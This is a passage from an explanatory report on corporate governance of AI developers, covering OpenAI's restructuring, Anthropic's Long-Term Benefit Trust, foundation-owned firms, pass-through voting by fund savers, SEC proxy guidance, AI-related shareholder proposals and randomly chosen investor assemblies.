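OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could raise money from investors, with a cap on their returns, and kept it under the non-profit's board. In late 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025 it withdrew the proposal to end the non-profit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise its charitable assets.

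In the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Special voting rights let the Foundation appoint and remove the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake.

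Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the Foundation therefore has a large financial interest in the company it controls. It can fund more grants when the company's share price rises, so delaying a model's release for safety reasons leaves less money for its own charitable work.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could both have gone to court to stop the restructuring, but they agreed not to, subject to conditions. Kathy Jennings set out Delaware's conditions in a *Statement of No Objection* (2025), and Rob Bonta set out California's in a memorandum of understanding. The main conditions concern safety and the separation of the two boards.

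- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. This is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, because shareholders' returns drop out of the calculation.
- A Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and can observe the company's board but not join it.
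- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who did not serve on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

The fourth condition is weak because two outsiders cannot outvote colleagues who sit on both boards, and those colleagues would have to judge their own decisions. But the conditions have an enforcer who can act without owning shares or getting the directors' consent. The 2025 talks suggest that such an enforcer matters, since OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control after hearing from the two states.

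Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given the non-profit roughly $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose he had paid for. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026), which listed the case as ongoing in July 2026, observes that two founders with rival visions of AI did not take their dispute to Congress or the public. They argued instead about charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control. Musk's donation, and the promises he says he received for it, gave him a basis to sue. OpenAI's mission names all of humanity, but someone who merely uses ChatGPT has no comparable promise to rely on.

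OpenAI may follow Anthropic onto the stock market. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement, but it had not decided when to list and warned that a listing might be a while away. If the Foundation keeps its appointment rights, new shareholders will have no more say over OpenAI's board than Anthropic's shareholders have over the Trust's four seats.

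### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's old non-profit board used its full power in 2023. On November 17, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The company's investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

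The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. It concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a worry about product safety. The crisis therefore shows little about how a purpose-driven board handles danger, but it is good evidence that a legal right to appoint and dismiss can fail within a week when employees and the firm that supplies the computers both oppose its use.

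If AI systems had done most of OpenAI's work, the employees' threat to leave would have mattered much less, and the board might have won. Automation would make it easier for conscientious trustees to dismiss a chief executive who is popular with staff. But it would also weaken the check that employees who can walk out place on bad trustees, and on founders who ignore good ones. Microsoft's threat would have kept its force, because a company that runs on AI needs computing power more than anything else.

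### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause alone. *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, by andreisavine, quotes the new version's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

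That may well be correct, since a pause by one of several close rivals might slow only the most careful developer. But Anthropic could have reasoned the same way when it made the promise, and the reasoning applies to any burdensome precaution that competitors won't copy. A board that accepts it in general will keep a safety commitment only while the burden is small or the law imposes the same commitment on everyone.

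The episode only partly tests the Trust, because under the 2023 policy the board approved changes after consulting the trustees, who had no veto, and the directors they had appointed were not yet a majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates that majority to April 14, 2026, when Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Five weeks later Jay Kreps, another Trust appointee, stepped down. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. According to loops, the seat was still empty in early October. Anthropic therefore lacked the board majority that the Trust exists to supply for months before the largest change to its ownership. The trustees could have restored that majority by filling the vacancy.

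Critics raised Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause when the company listed. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the charge that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned commitment. Within a week they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Nolan calls the split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it acrimonious.

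Anthropic answers that a slowdown has to bind the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents self-improving AI as central to the business and says Anthropic would lose to rivals without it. The company agrees to embed outside evaluators in its work but will not slow down alone. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists safety practice "backstopped by law" among the company's aims. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. She promises a report every year, twice as often as Delaware requires. The trustees contribute a closing commentary. Anthropic still defines success in these reports, and Gadinis argues that the company's mission "needs machinery".

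*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and concludes that all three resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. This is too sweeping, because Anthropic accepted a large commercial risk on a matter of principle in the same month that it gave up the pause. It refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which endangered its business with military contractors. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. However, Anthropic's management made the decision to refuse, so it is better evidence about the founders than about the Trust.

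### How a mission drifts when nobody abandons it

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described what they called amoral drift, in which a company loses its scruples even though its owners have some.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders with one share each. A share is worth $100 if the company keeps a costly safety rule and $110 if it drops the rule. A buyer who plans to drop it offers $105 a share, on condition that a majority accepts, and can then force the remaining shareholders to sell at $104. Each shareholder would give up $5 to keep the rule if the decision were hers alone, but her one share will almost certainly not decide the outcome. If the bid succeeds without her, she gets $1 less for having refused, and if it fails, she keeps her share either way. So all the shareholders accept and the buyer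 drops the rule, even though the same people might have voted to keep it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose need for capital grew quickly after the launch of ChatGPT. A controlling trust or foundation blocks the route in the example, because the buyer can acquire all the ordinary shares and still not choose the directors who decide about the rule. This is the best argument for such a body, and it holds however many people the company employs.

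The company's financial commitments can also put pressure on its directors. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The share sale comfortably covers the first year. After that the company must earn the money or raise more, and its suppliers' contracts determine when it can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner finds no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to press Anthropic, but suppliers may not need to. Even a director who cares only about humanity has to keep the company solvent if she thinks humanity is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and the trustees would face the same financial commitments if they replaced her.

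A trust can also drift from its purpose through its appointments. Kingston notes that the trustees with a background in AI safety had left by mid-2026. The three remaining trustees he counted were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. In his view, they knew a lot about foreign policy and economic disruption but less about how an AI system might escape control. Mowshowitz likewise sees the trust as a sound governance body but not a safety body. Capable people left and the remaining trustees chose others they respected, so the change did not require anyone to betray the mission.

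### Older companies under foundations

Foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe for more than a century. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the capital of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and about 77 percent of its votes. A foundation also controls the brewer Carlsberg. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the capital without voting rights, and a separate body of trustees with almost no capital casts 93 percent of the votes. Bosch's structure is close to Anthropic's, apart from the founders' share.

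Most of the statistical evidence on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, and it is favourable. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that these companies survived longer than others, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies owned by foundations performed at least as well as other listed Danish companies. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) reported that foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid their staff more and kept them longer. But founders tend to give foundations companies that are already healthy, so part of the difference probably predates foundation ownership.

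A foundation-owned company can also be stable and pay decently without serving a public mission. The British drug industry's trade association suspended Novo Nordisk in 2023 over serious breaches of its code in promoting weight-loss treatment. Bosch paid a fine of 90 million euros in 2019 for its part in the diesel emissions scandal. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power most forcefully in late 2025, when it intervened because the company was losing ground to a competitor. The chair and six other independent directors left after a dispute over how far to renew the board, and the Foundation's own chair took over. A controlling foundation can get its way, but in this case it wanted a more successful business.

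The comparison applies only partly to AI companies. Many of the older companies grew slowly out of their own profits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI need more outside capital than any of them did. Danish foundations also have a public supervisor, which must approve changes to their charters and can remove board members who fail in their duties. Anthropic's Trust has no such supervisor. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that companies did better when their foundation kept its distance, with separate people and separate meetings. This finding is directly relevant to OpenAI because most of its foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too, whereas Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board.

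### To whom do the trustees answer?

Investors complain that nobody chose the people who guard a company's mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, examine companies that take money from profit-seeking investors and then let others decide how much profit to give up. In their abstract, reproduced on LexBlog, they call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" and find only one earlier case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought that company in 2000 and left its social mission to an independent board that picked its own members. In 2021, after pressure from the board, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states withdrew investments from Unilever, which then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee who kept selling in the territories. Fried and Reiter conclude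 that the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

Ben & Jerry's is a single case and weak support for a general rule. Its board could make an announcement but could not stop its parent company from selling the business, whereas Anthropic's Trust elects most of the directors who would approve such a sale. More power would have made that failure less likely, but it would also have made the board's mistakes harder for anyone else to correct. This second effect is the part of the objection that applies to AI companies.

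Customers and the public can also object that they did not choose the trustees and cannot remove them. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law but, unlike the trust in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, it has enforcers, who are named in its founding agreement. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by John Morley and colleagues, they are the company itself and groups of shareholders that have held enough stock for long enough. The Trust is supposed to resist the financial interests of these same parties. They have much less reason to sue trustees for neglecting humanity than for neglecting the company's finances. A trustee who seeks reappointment each year needs the approval of only a few fellow trustees.

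OpenAI's Foundation answers to two attorneys general, who answer to voters. This gives the public an indirect way to hold the Foundation accountable, but it works only if the attorneys general have the staff and the will to monitor what an AI developer does.

None of these rights depends on human labour. If a foundation controlled the shrinking firm, it would appoint the same number of directors with 300 employees as with 2,400. But its oversight does depend on the attention of a few part-time trustees, who get most of their information about the company from the company itself. As AI drafts more of the board papers and does more of the research, trustees may approve directors based on summaries with far too many sources for them to check. The evaluators whom Anthropic has agreed to host could help if they reported directly to the trustees and the trustees could hire their own experts. Making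 the trustees answerable as well as better informed would also require giving someone outside the power to appoint or dismiss at least one of them, as the Danish supervisor can.

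## Can people steer companies by voting the shares their funds hold?

Shareholders can vote even if a company no longer needs workers, but people who save through a fund normally leave those votes to its manager. Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors decide how the fund votes the shares it holds for them. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, began offering it in 2022, and its main competitors followed.

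### How a saver's vote reaches the meeting

Suppose someone has $10,000 in an American index fund that owns shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Each spring Alphabet sends its shareholders, including the fund, a proxy statement listing the items for the annual meeting and the board's recommendation on each. Few shareholders attend, so most vote by proxy, meaning a representative votes for them.

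The fund's board could decide these votes but rarely does. A fund industry association told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American funds, that boards typically delegate voting to the investment adviser, the firm that manages the portfolio. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) also cites the association's figure that the average fund voted on 1,504 proposals at American companies in the 2017 season. A saver who spent five minutes on each would need about 125 hours.

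Advisers buy research and recommendations from proxy advisory firms, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, which can also submit their votes. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) traces the practice to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's fiduciary duty. The SEC adopted the same principle in 2003, and most advisers came to believe that they had to vote on everything. Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees fund managers, thinks this gave a few proxy firms power over companies in which they own no shares.

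Under pass-through voting, savers pick a voting policy from a menu before the season starts. If a fund owns a million Alphabet shares and savers with 5 percent of the fund choose the same policy, the adviser votes 50,000 of those shares by that policy. The adviser still uses its own policy to vote the shares of savers who didn't choose one.

Savers therefore choose a set of rules and usually don't see the individual proposals. David Reiner, who runs the programme at the fund manager Vanguard, defends this design in Governance Intelligence's *How pass-through voting is rewriting the rules of corporate influence* (2026). He argues that thousands of decisions would overwhelm people and that even a long list of options would make some give up, so Vanguard offers five. But this means a saver cannot support one proposal about AI and oppose the next. Some of BlackRock's large clients can, because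 they hold their shares in separate accounts.

Proxy firms also write most of the policies. All sixteen on BlackRock's menu come from ISS, Glass Lewis or a smaller rival, Egan-Jones. A saver who rejects the fund manager's judgement usually hands the vote to one of the firms whose influence Daly wants to reduce.

### What savers chose in 2026

Vanguard runs the largest voting programme for individual savers. It had 507,000 participants, up from 82,000 in 2025, and their holdings rose from $9 billion to $151 billion (Vanguard, 2026). The programme covers about $4 trillion, so participants hold 3.8 percent of the eligible money. Reiner puts the number of eligible investors at 22 million, so about 2.3 percent of them take part.

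The choices have also changed. The table shows the percentage of participating money under each policy in Vanguard's funds.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the company's board | 17 | 30 | 24 | 38 |
| Follow the Vanguard fund's own policy | 36 | 43 | 35 | 28 |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Not offered | Not offered | 23 | 22 |
| Glass Lewis ESG (environmental, social and governance) | 45 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
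| Copy the other shareholders | Not offered | Not offered | 1 | 1 |
| Do not vote | 2 | 2 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The most popular choice among Vanguard's savers in 2026 was to vote as the company's directors recommend, which puts no pressure on the directors. Another 28 percent of the money for which savers chose a policy follows the one Vanguard would have applied anyway. If Vanguard's eligible funds hold 10 percent of a company, savers' choices at 2026 rates direct 0.38 percent of the company's votes. Only about 0.13 percent of the company's votes follow a policy that differs from both the directors' recommendations and the fund's default.

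People express more interest than they act on. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, in which 85 percent thought it important that managers consider their preferences and 55 percent were strongly interested in programmes like this one. Participation could still grow quickly. Vanguard will extend the programme to all its American share index funds in 2027, and investors have already chosen policies for a further $120 billion. Assemblies of randomly chosen investors, or AI systems that vote on a saver's instructions, might supply some of the attention that individual savers lack.

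In a workplace retirement plan, the employer or other sponsor may choose the voting policy for savers. Nearly 80 sponsors had joined by 2026, with more than one million savers in their plans, up from just over 100,000 a year earlier, according to Vanguard (2025). Sponsors' choices thus cover about twice as many people as the 507,000 participants in the headline count. An employer that is replacing staff with AI could choose to have its workers' pension savings voted in line with company boards, without needing the workers' consent.

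BlackRock's participation looks much higher. On June 30, 2026, clients holding $923 billion, or 23 percent of the eligible $3.96 trillion, were using its programme. But BlackRock started with institutions, and when a pension fund with a million members selects a voting policy, its trustees choose for them. State Street (2025), the third of the large index managers, offered up to 11 outside policies in funds worth about $1.9 trillion, more than 80 percent of the index share holdings eligible for its programme. It reported in June 2025 that adoption among investors in its American funds had grown by 63 percent.

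### When a choice makes savers worse off

A fund's investors may care about things that its manager ignores, but the manager may know more about the company. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) models this trade-off. A fund owns all of a company's shares on behalf of an odd number of investors, with one share each. A proposal is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value by 1 per share. The manager has information about which will happen, which is correct with probability *p*, and the investors have none. Each investor also has a personal stake *x* in the proposal for other reasons, such as its effect on the environment. This stake is positive for those who like the proposal and negative for those who dislike it.

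An investor's decision matters only if the other votes are evenly split. Suppose she likes the proposal. If she votes for it herself, it passes and she expects to gain *x*, because as far as she knows, its average effect on the company's value is zero. If she delegates, the manager supports it half the time, and only when his information is favourable. In those cases the expected gain in value is 2*p* − 1, so her expected gain from delegating is ½(2*p* − 1 + *x*). This is more than *x* whenever *x* is below 2*p* − 1. The same reasoning applies to opponents, so people with moderate views delegate and people with strong views keep their votes.

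The table shows the average gain per investor in an example with five investors and a manager who is right 75 percent of the time. The threshold is 0.5, and personal stakes range from −1.5 to 1.5. Moderates, whose stakes are between −0.5 and 0.5, make up an average of 60 percent of investors in one group and 30 percent in a more polarised group. The totals are Malenko and Malenko's, and the breakdown follows from their formula.

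| Source of the gain | Manager casts all votes | Choice, 60 percent moderates | Choice, 30 percent moderates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better-informed decisions | 0.250 | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Outcomes closer to investors' own views | 0 | 0.031 | 0.109 |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.241 |

Letting investors choose whether to keep their votes helps the moderate group slightly and harms the polarised one. An investor who keeps her vote expresses her view, but she also makes it less likely that the manager's information decides the outcome, and the other four investors bear most of that loss. Forcing everyone to vote is worse still. The same formula gives gains of 0.103 for the moderate group and 0.145 for the polarised one.

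The result changes if investors all want the same thing. Those who know more than the manager vote, the rest delegate, and choice does at least as well as either alternative. An example is an ordinary governance question at a company that a local pension fund knows well. However, if information takes effort to gather, a manager with fewer votes has less reason to gather it. Her decisions get worse, more investors stop delegating to her, and she studies the companies even less. Malenko and Malenko also show that a manager might offer choice to stop investors withdrawing their money, even when it makes investors as a group worse off.

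The losses in practice are probably smaller than the example suggests. The model treats savers who choose a ready-made policy as uninformed voters, but a proxy firm does research before it applies one. Participating savers also hold under 4 percent of Vanguard's eligible money, so the manager still casts nearly all the votes. The model also assumes that the manager is well informed, which is a more serious problem for companies run by AI. If the AI's actions are so hard for outsiders to follow that the manager is right only 55 percent of the time, leaving every vote to her is worth 0.05 instead of 0.25. Savers then lose little by voting for themselves, but neither they nor the manager can reliably tell harmful proposals from useful ones.

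### Permission to stop voting

On December 1, 2026, the SEC published guidance, release IA-7041, on the duties of advisers to index funds and other funds that invest by formula. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirms that an adviser need not accept the authority to vote. The adviser can agree with the client on one of several arrangements.

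- It can leave the shares unvoted.
- It can vote "abstain" on everything, which helps a company reach the minimum attendance that makes a meeting valid. A September 2026 paper by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, which the SEC cites, estimates that about 3 percent of meetings would fall short without index funds.
- It can vote only on certain matters, such as mergers or contested board elections.
- It can use mirror voting, which means splitting the fund's votes in the same proportions as those of the other shareholders.
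- It can use pass-through voting.

Mirror voting can change who wins, even though it seems neutral because it leaves the percentages unchanged. Suppose a company's managers own 30 of its 100 shares and oppose a proposal to have outsiders test its AI. Independent shareholders own 45 and support the proposal by 30 to 15. Index funds own the remaining 25. If the funds support the proposal, it passes by 55 to 45. If they mirror the other shareholders, they cast 10 votes for and 15 against, and it fails by 40 to 60. If they don't vote, it fails by 30 to 45. Abstaining can reduce the proposal's share of the vote further, because some companies count abstentions in the total, and support would then be 30 votes out of 100. When index funds mirror, abstain or don't vote, the other voters gain influence, and those voters nearly always include company insiders.

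The guidance requires full disclosure and the client's informed consent. But the client is normally the fund, and the fund's board can set the terms of voting for all its investors. A saver could therefore lose even the vote the manager casts on her behalf, without being asked. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, told advisers that it was "time to break with the status quo" and stressed that the alternatives were cheaper.

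The *INDEX Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would make some of this compulsory for advisers that control more than 1 percent of a company's votes through index funds and related holdings. They would have to vote in proportion to savers' instructions and leave uninstructed shares unvoted on most important matters, including director elections, mergers and shareholder proposals. If a decision needs a majority of all existing shares, an adviser could vote the uninstructed ones in proportion to other shareholders' votes. The sponsors argue, in the Office of Senator Grassley's *INDEX Act* summary, that Congress already stops brokers from voting customers' shares in board elections without instructions.

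The bill lets an adviser choose not to ask savers for voting instructions, and an adviser who doesn't ask isn't liable for failing to vote. Malenko and Malenko nonetheless treat it as compulsory pass-through voting. Because asking millions of savers is expensive and not voting is free, many advisers would probably not vote. The bill has not left the Senate's banking committee.

A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Empowering Shareholders Act of 2026* (2026), would favour boards even more. It would give an index fund's adviser four options on non-routine matters: follow savers' instructions, follow the company's board, abstain or mirror the other shareholders. Shareholder proposals are non-routine, so an adviser who thought a company was handling AI recklessly could no longer support a proposal on its own judgement, though it could always oppose one by following the board.

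### What happened to proposals about AI

Under SEC Rule 14a-8, shareholders who meet certain conditions can put a proposal on a company's ballot, but people who invest through a fund cannot, because the fund is the shareholder. The proposals are not legally binding, though companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

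Investors filed 18 proposals about AI in the first half of 2026, and 13 reached a vote (Mishra, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, 2026). The investors asked for reports on data centres, privacy, misinformation and changes to the workforce. Average support was 7.8 percent, down from 10.4 percent at the same point in 2025. Most of the votes took place at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), average support at these companies fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026.

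The proposal with the most support asked Amazon to report on whether AI data centres would stop it from meeting its climate targets. It received 18.4 percent of the vote, down from 20.1 percent in 2025. Support for a proposal on the risks of misusing outside data to train AI held steady, at 12.3 percent at Alphabet and 10.2 percent at Meta. Proposals about how boards should organise themselves received less support. Only 3.7 percent at Alphabet voted to make the audit committee responsible for AI. An Amazon proposal for an advisory council on AI with a focus on workers received the least support, though the published figure of 0.001 percent looks too low to be right. A few other kinds of company also faced votes on AI. Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders voted in 2025 on a board committee for AI, and Walmart's voted in 2026 on a proposal about the effects of AI and automation on its workforce.

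A company can make changes even when a shareholder proposal gets few votes. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. The company may have acted partly because investors were asking questions, but the vote, which came later, did not cause the change.

Fewer proposals of any kind now reach shareholders. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026. McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues counted 334 votes in the season to June 2026, compared with 391 and 627 in the two seasons before (*Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*). Environmental and social proposals fell fastest. Mishra counted 389 such proposals on ballots by mid-2024 and 162 by mid-2026, and none of the 162 won a majority.

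The decline is partly due to the political climate and falling support, and partly to a change at the SEC. Its staff used to review companies' reasons for leaving a proposal off the ballot, but largely stopped for the 2026 season. In 2025, for example, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, the investors withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

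The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (September 2026) proposes to abolish the federal rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. If the change takes effect, savers could gain more control over their funds' votes just as most proposals about AI disappear from the ballots. They would still vote on directors, and those votes have more legal force, but a vote against a director does not specify what the company should change.

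### Founders' shares and richer savers' votes

At some of the companies that matter most for AI, outside investors cannot win a vote even when most of them agree. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they make up 6.9 percent of its shares but 58.9 percent of its votes. Its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7 percent of the votes. At Meta, founders control 60.8 percent. Anthropic's founders have similar control over its general vote through their special share. Alphabet's Class C shares, 45 percent of its total, carry no votes, so a fund that owns them has no votes from them to pass through to its savers.

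Alphabet does not publish vote results by share class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share was voted with the board, then removing those votes.

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Support as counted (percent) | Estimate without Class B (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per share | 31.1 | 95.9 |
| Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2 | 37.6 |
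| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| Climate goals and data centre power | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Water use in AI development | 1.5 | 4.6 |

Founders' shares therefore explain why Alphabet still has unequal voting, but every one of the AI proposals would have failed even if all shares had carried equal votes. The fund managers and other institutions that hold most of the remaining shares mostly sided with the board. Pass-through voting could change that only if large numbers of savers disagreed with those institutions.

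Voting by share also gives wealthier investors more say. Someone with $2 million in a fund has 200 times the say of someone with $10,000, and a person with no savings has none. Among people who hold Vanguard's funds directly, 38 percent of participants under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16 percent of those aged 62 to 80. Across all participants, weighted by the money they held, the figure was 12 percent. The two measures cover somewhat different groups, but younger people generally have less saved, so their preferences count for less. The average holding per participant rose from about $110,000 in 2025 to almost $300,000 in 2026, perhaps because large retirement plans joined.

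Automation could change who casts a firm's share votes, even though cutting staff would not remove any of those votes. An employee who loses her job and sells her fund holding to pay the rent gives up her say in every company the fund owns, and that say passes to people who can afford to keep saving.

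## Could random assemblies or AI delegates vote for fund investors?

Pass-through voting requires more attention than most savers can spare. Only 11 percent of individual investors vote even when they receive their own ballots, according to an article from ECGI, a European corporate governance institute. Two proposed reforms are meant to address this problem. An investor assembly would be a small, randomly chosen group of savers paid to study the issues on behalf of everyone in the fund. An AI delegate would learn one saver's views and predict how she would vote on each proposal.

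### The case against a menu of policies

Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) make the case for assemblies in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*. At the median company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold about 22 percent of the shares and cast about 29 percent of the votes. Hart and colleagues argue that neither the funds' investors nor the wider public has good reason to accept this power.

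The three managers voted the same way on only 31 percent of a hundred environmental and social resolutions at very large companies between 2021 and 2023. BlackRock supported 73 percent of the resolutions on civil rights and racial equity, while Vanguard opposed all of them. Fund managers might say they vote for whatever earns the most money, and honest disagreement about profits could explain part of that gap, but their own values probably explain some of it too. Dissatisfied savers often can't leave, because a workplace retirement plan may offer only one cheap and diversified fund.

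Hart and colleagues think pass-through voting cannot solve the problem, because few savers choose a policy and those who do mostly hand their votes to proxy firms. The fund manager also decides which policies savers can choose from. One advantage of pass-through voting over an assembly is that each participant has personally agreed to the policy.

### Choosing 150 savers by lot

Under their plan, a large index fund would hold a lottery every autumn. Investors would receive tickets in proportion to their holdings, so someone with $20,000 in the fund would be twice as likely to be chosen as someone with $10,000. The fund would draw 150 people, balance the group by characteristics such as gender, and replace anyone who declined with a similar investor. Each member would have one vote. Vanguard's S&P 500 funds hold $1.2 trillion, so an investor with $10,000 in them would have roughly a one in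 800,000 chance of selection each year.

The members would spend a first weekend proposing topics in small groups, and the whole assembly would pick two or more. A committee of members would choose the experts and the briefing material. After studying this material for a month, the assembly would meet for a second weekend to write voting guidelines. For example, members might direct the fund to support cuts in carbon emissions that cost less than $100 a ton. Hart and colleagues want assemblies to decide how much profit to give up for other values, and would leave technical matters such as hedging to specialists.

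The fund would apply the guidelines to individual proposals, and the next year's assembly could tighten them if it disliked the results. The guidelines would be advisory at first, but a manager who overruled them would have to give detailed reasons. Savers could opt out and use pass-through voting instead, even after seeing what the assembly decided.

A group of 150 can differ from the fund's investors by chance. Suppose investors with 49 percent of the money favour a guideline and the debate changes nobody's mind. If a simple majority were enough, the assembly would adopt the guideline about 37 percent of the time. Hart and colleagues set the threshold at 60 percent, or 90 votes, which reduces the risk to less than half a percent. (These figures come from the binomial formula and are slightly higher than the published ones.) They leave aside the opposite error, in which a guideline with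 majority support fails. A guideline that 55 percent favour would get 90 votes about one time in eight. The high threshold therefore protects the existing voting policy, which the manager wrote.

Cost is a weak objection for a fund of this size. Hart and colleagues budget about $1.1 million for two in-person weekends, including travel, lodging and $200 a day for each member. That comes to about one cent a year for a saver with $10,000 in Vanguard's S&P 500 funds.

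### Two pension schemes try an assembly

*Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest trial, at Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a 30 billion euro Dutch fund for retail workers, whose members cannot switch to another fund. In early 2024 the fund invited 20,000 randomly chosen members to join an assembly on responsible investment. Only 154 volunteered. The organisers selected a group that resembled the membership in age, income, ethnicity and other respects, and 49 people attended three days of briefings and debate. Each was offered 360 euros plus travel and childcare.

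The share of participants with no opinion on whether the fund should invest more sustainably fell from two-thirds before the assembly to 16 percent afterwards, and support for doing so rose from 24 to 63 percent. The share willing to accept lower returns for social or environmental benefits barely changed, from 56 to 53 percent. The debate seems to have helped people work out what their existing values implied for an unfamiliar question.

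The assembly made 49 recommendations. According to IPE, a pensions publication, the board agreed to put more emphasis on social issues and set stricter timelines for pressing companies on climate. A narrow majority of the assembly also wanted to raise impact investments from 1 to 10 percent of the portfolio. Such investments fund unlisted companies' projects with a social or environmental aim, and they may earn less. The board cut the proposed ceiling to 5 percent, then put the question to the full membership and promised to carry out the most popular answer.

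In that 2025 vote, 13,691 members took part, and about 6 percent of those the fund emailed responded. After Bauer and colleagues adjusted the results for age, gender, income and membership status, 41.5 percent had chosen to expand impact investing, 31.3 percent to keep it at the same level and 13.2 percent to stop it. The other 14 percent had no opinion. The fund is adding between 300 million and 1.2 billion euros to its impact investments.

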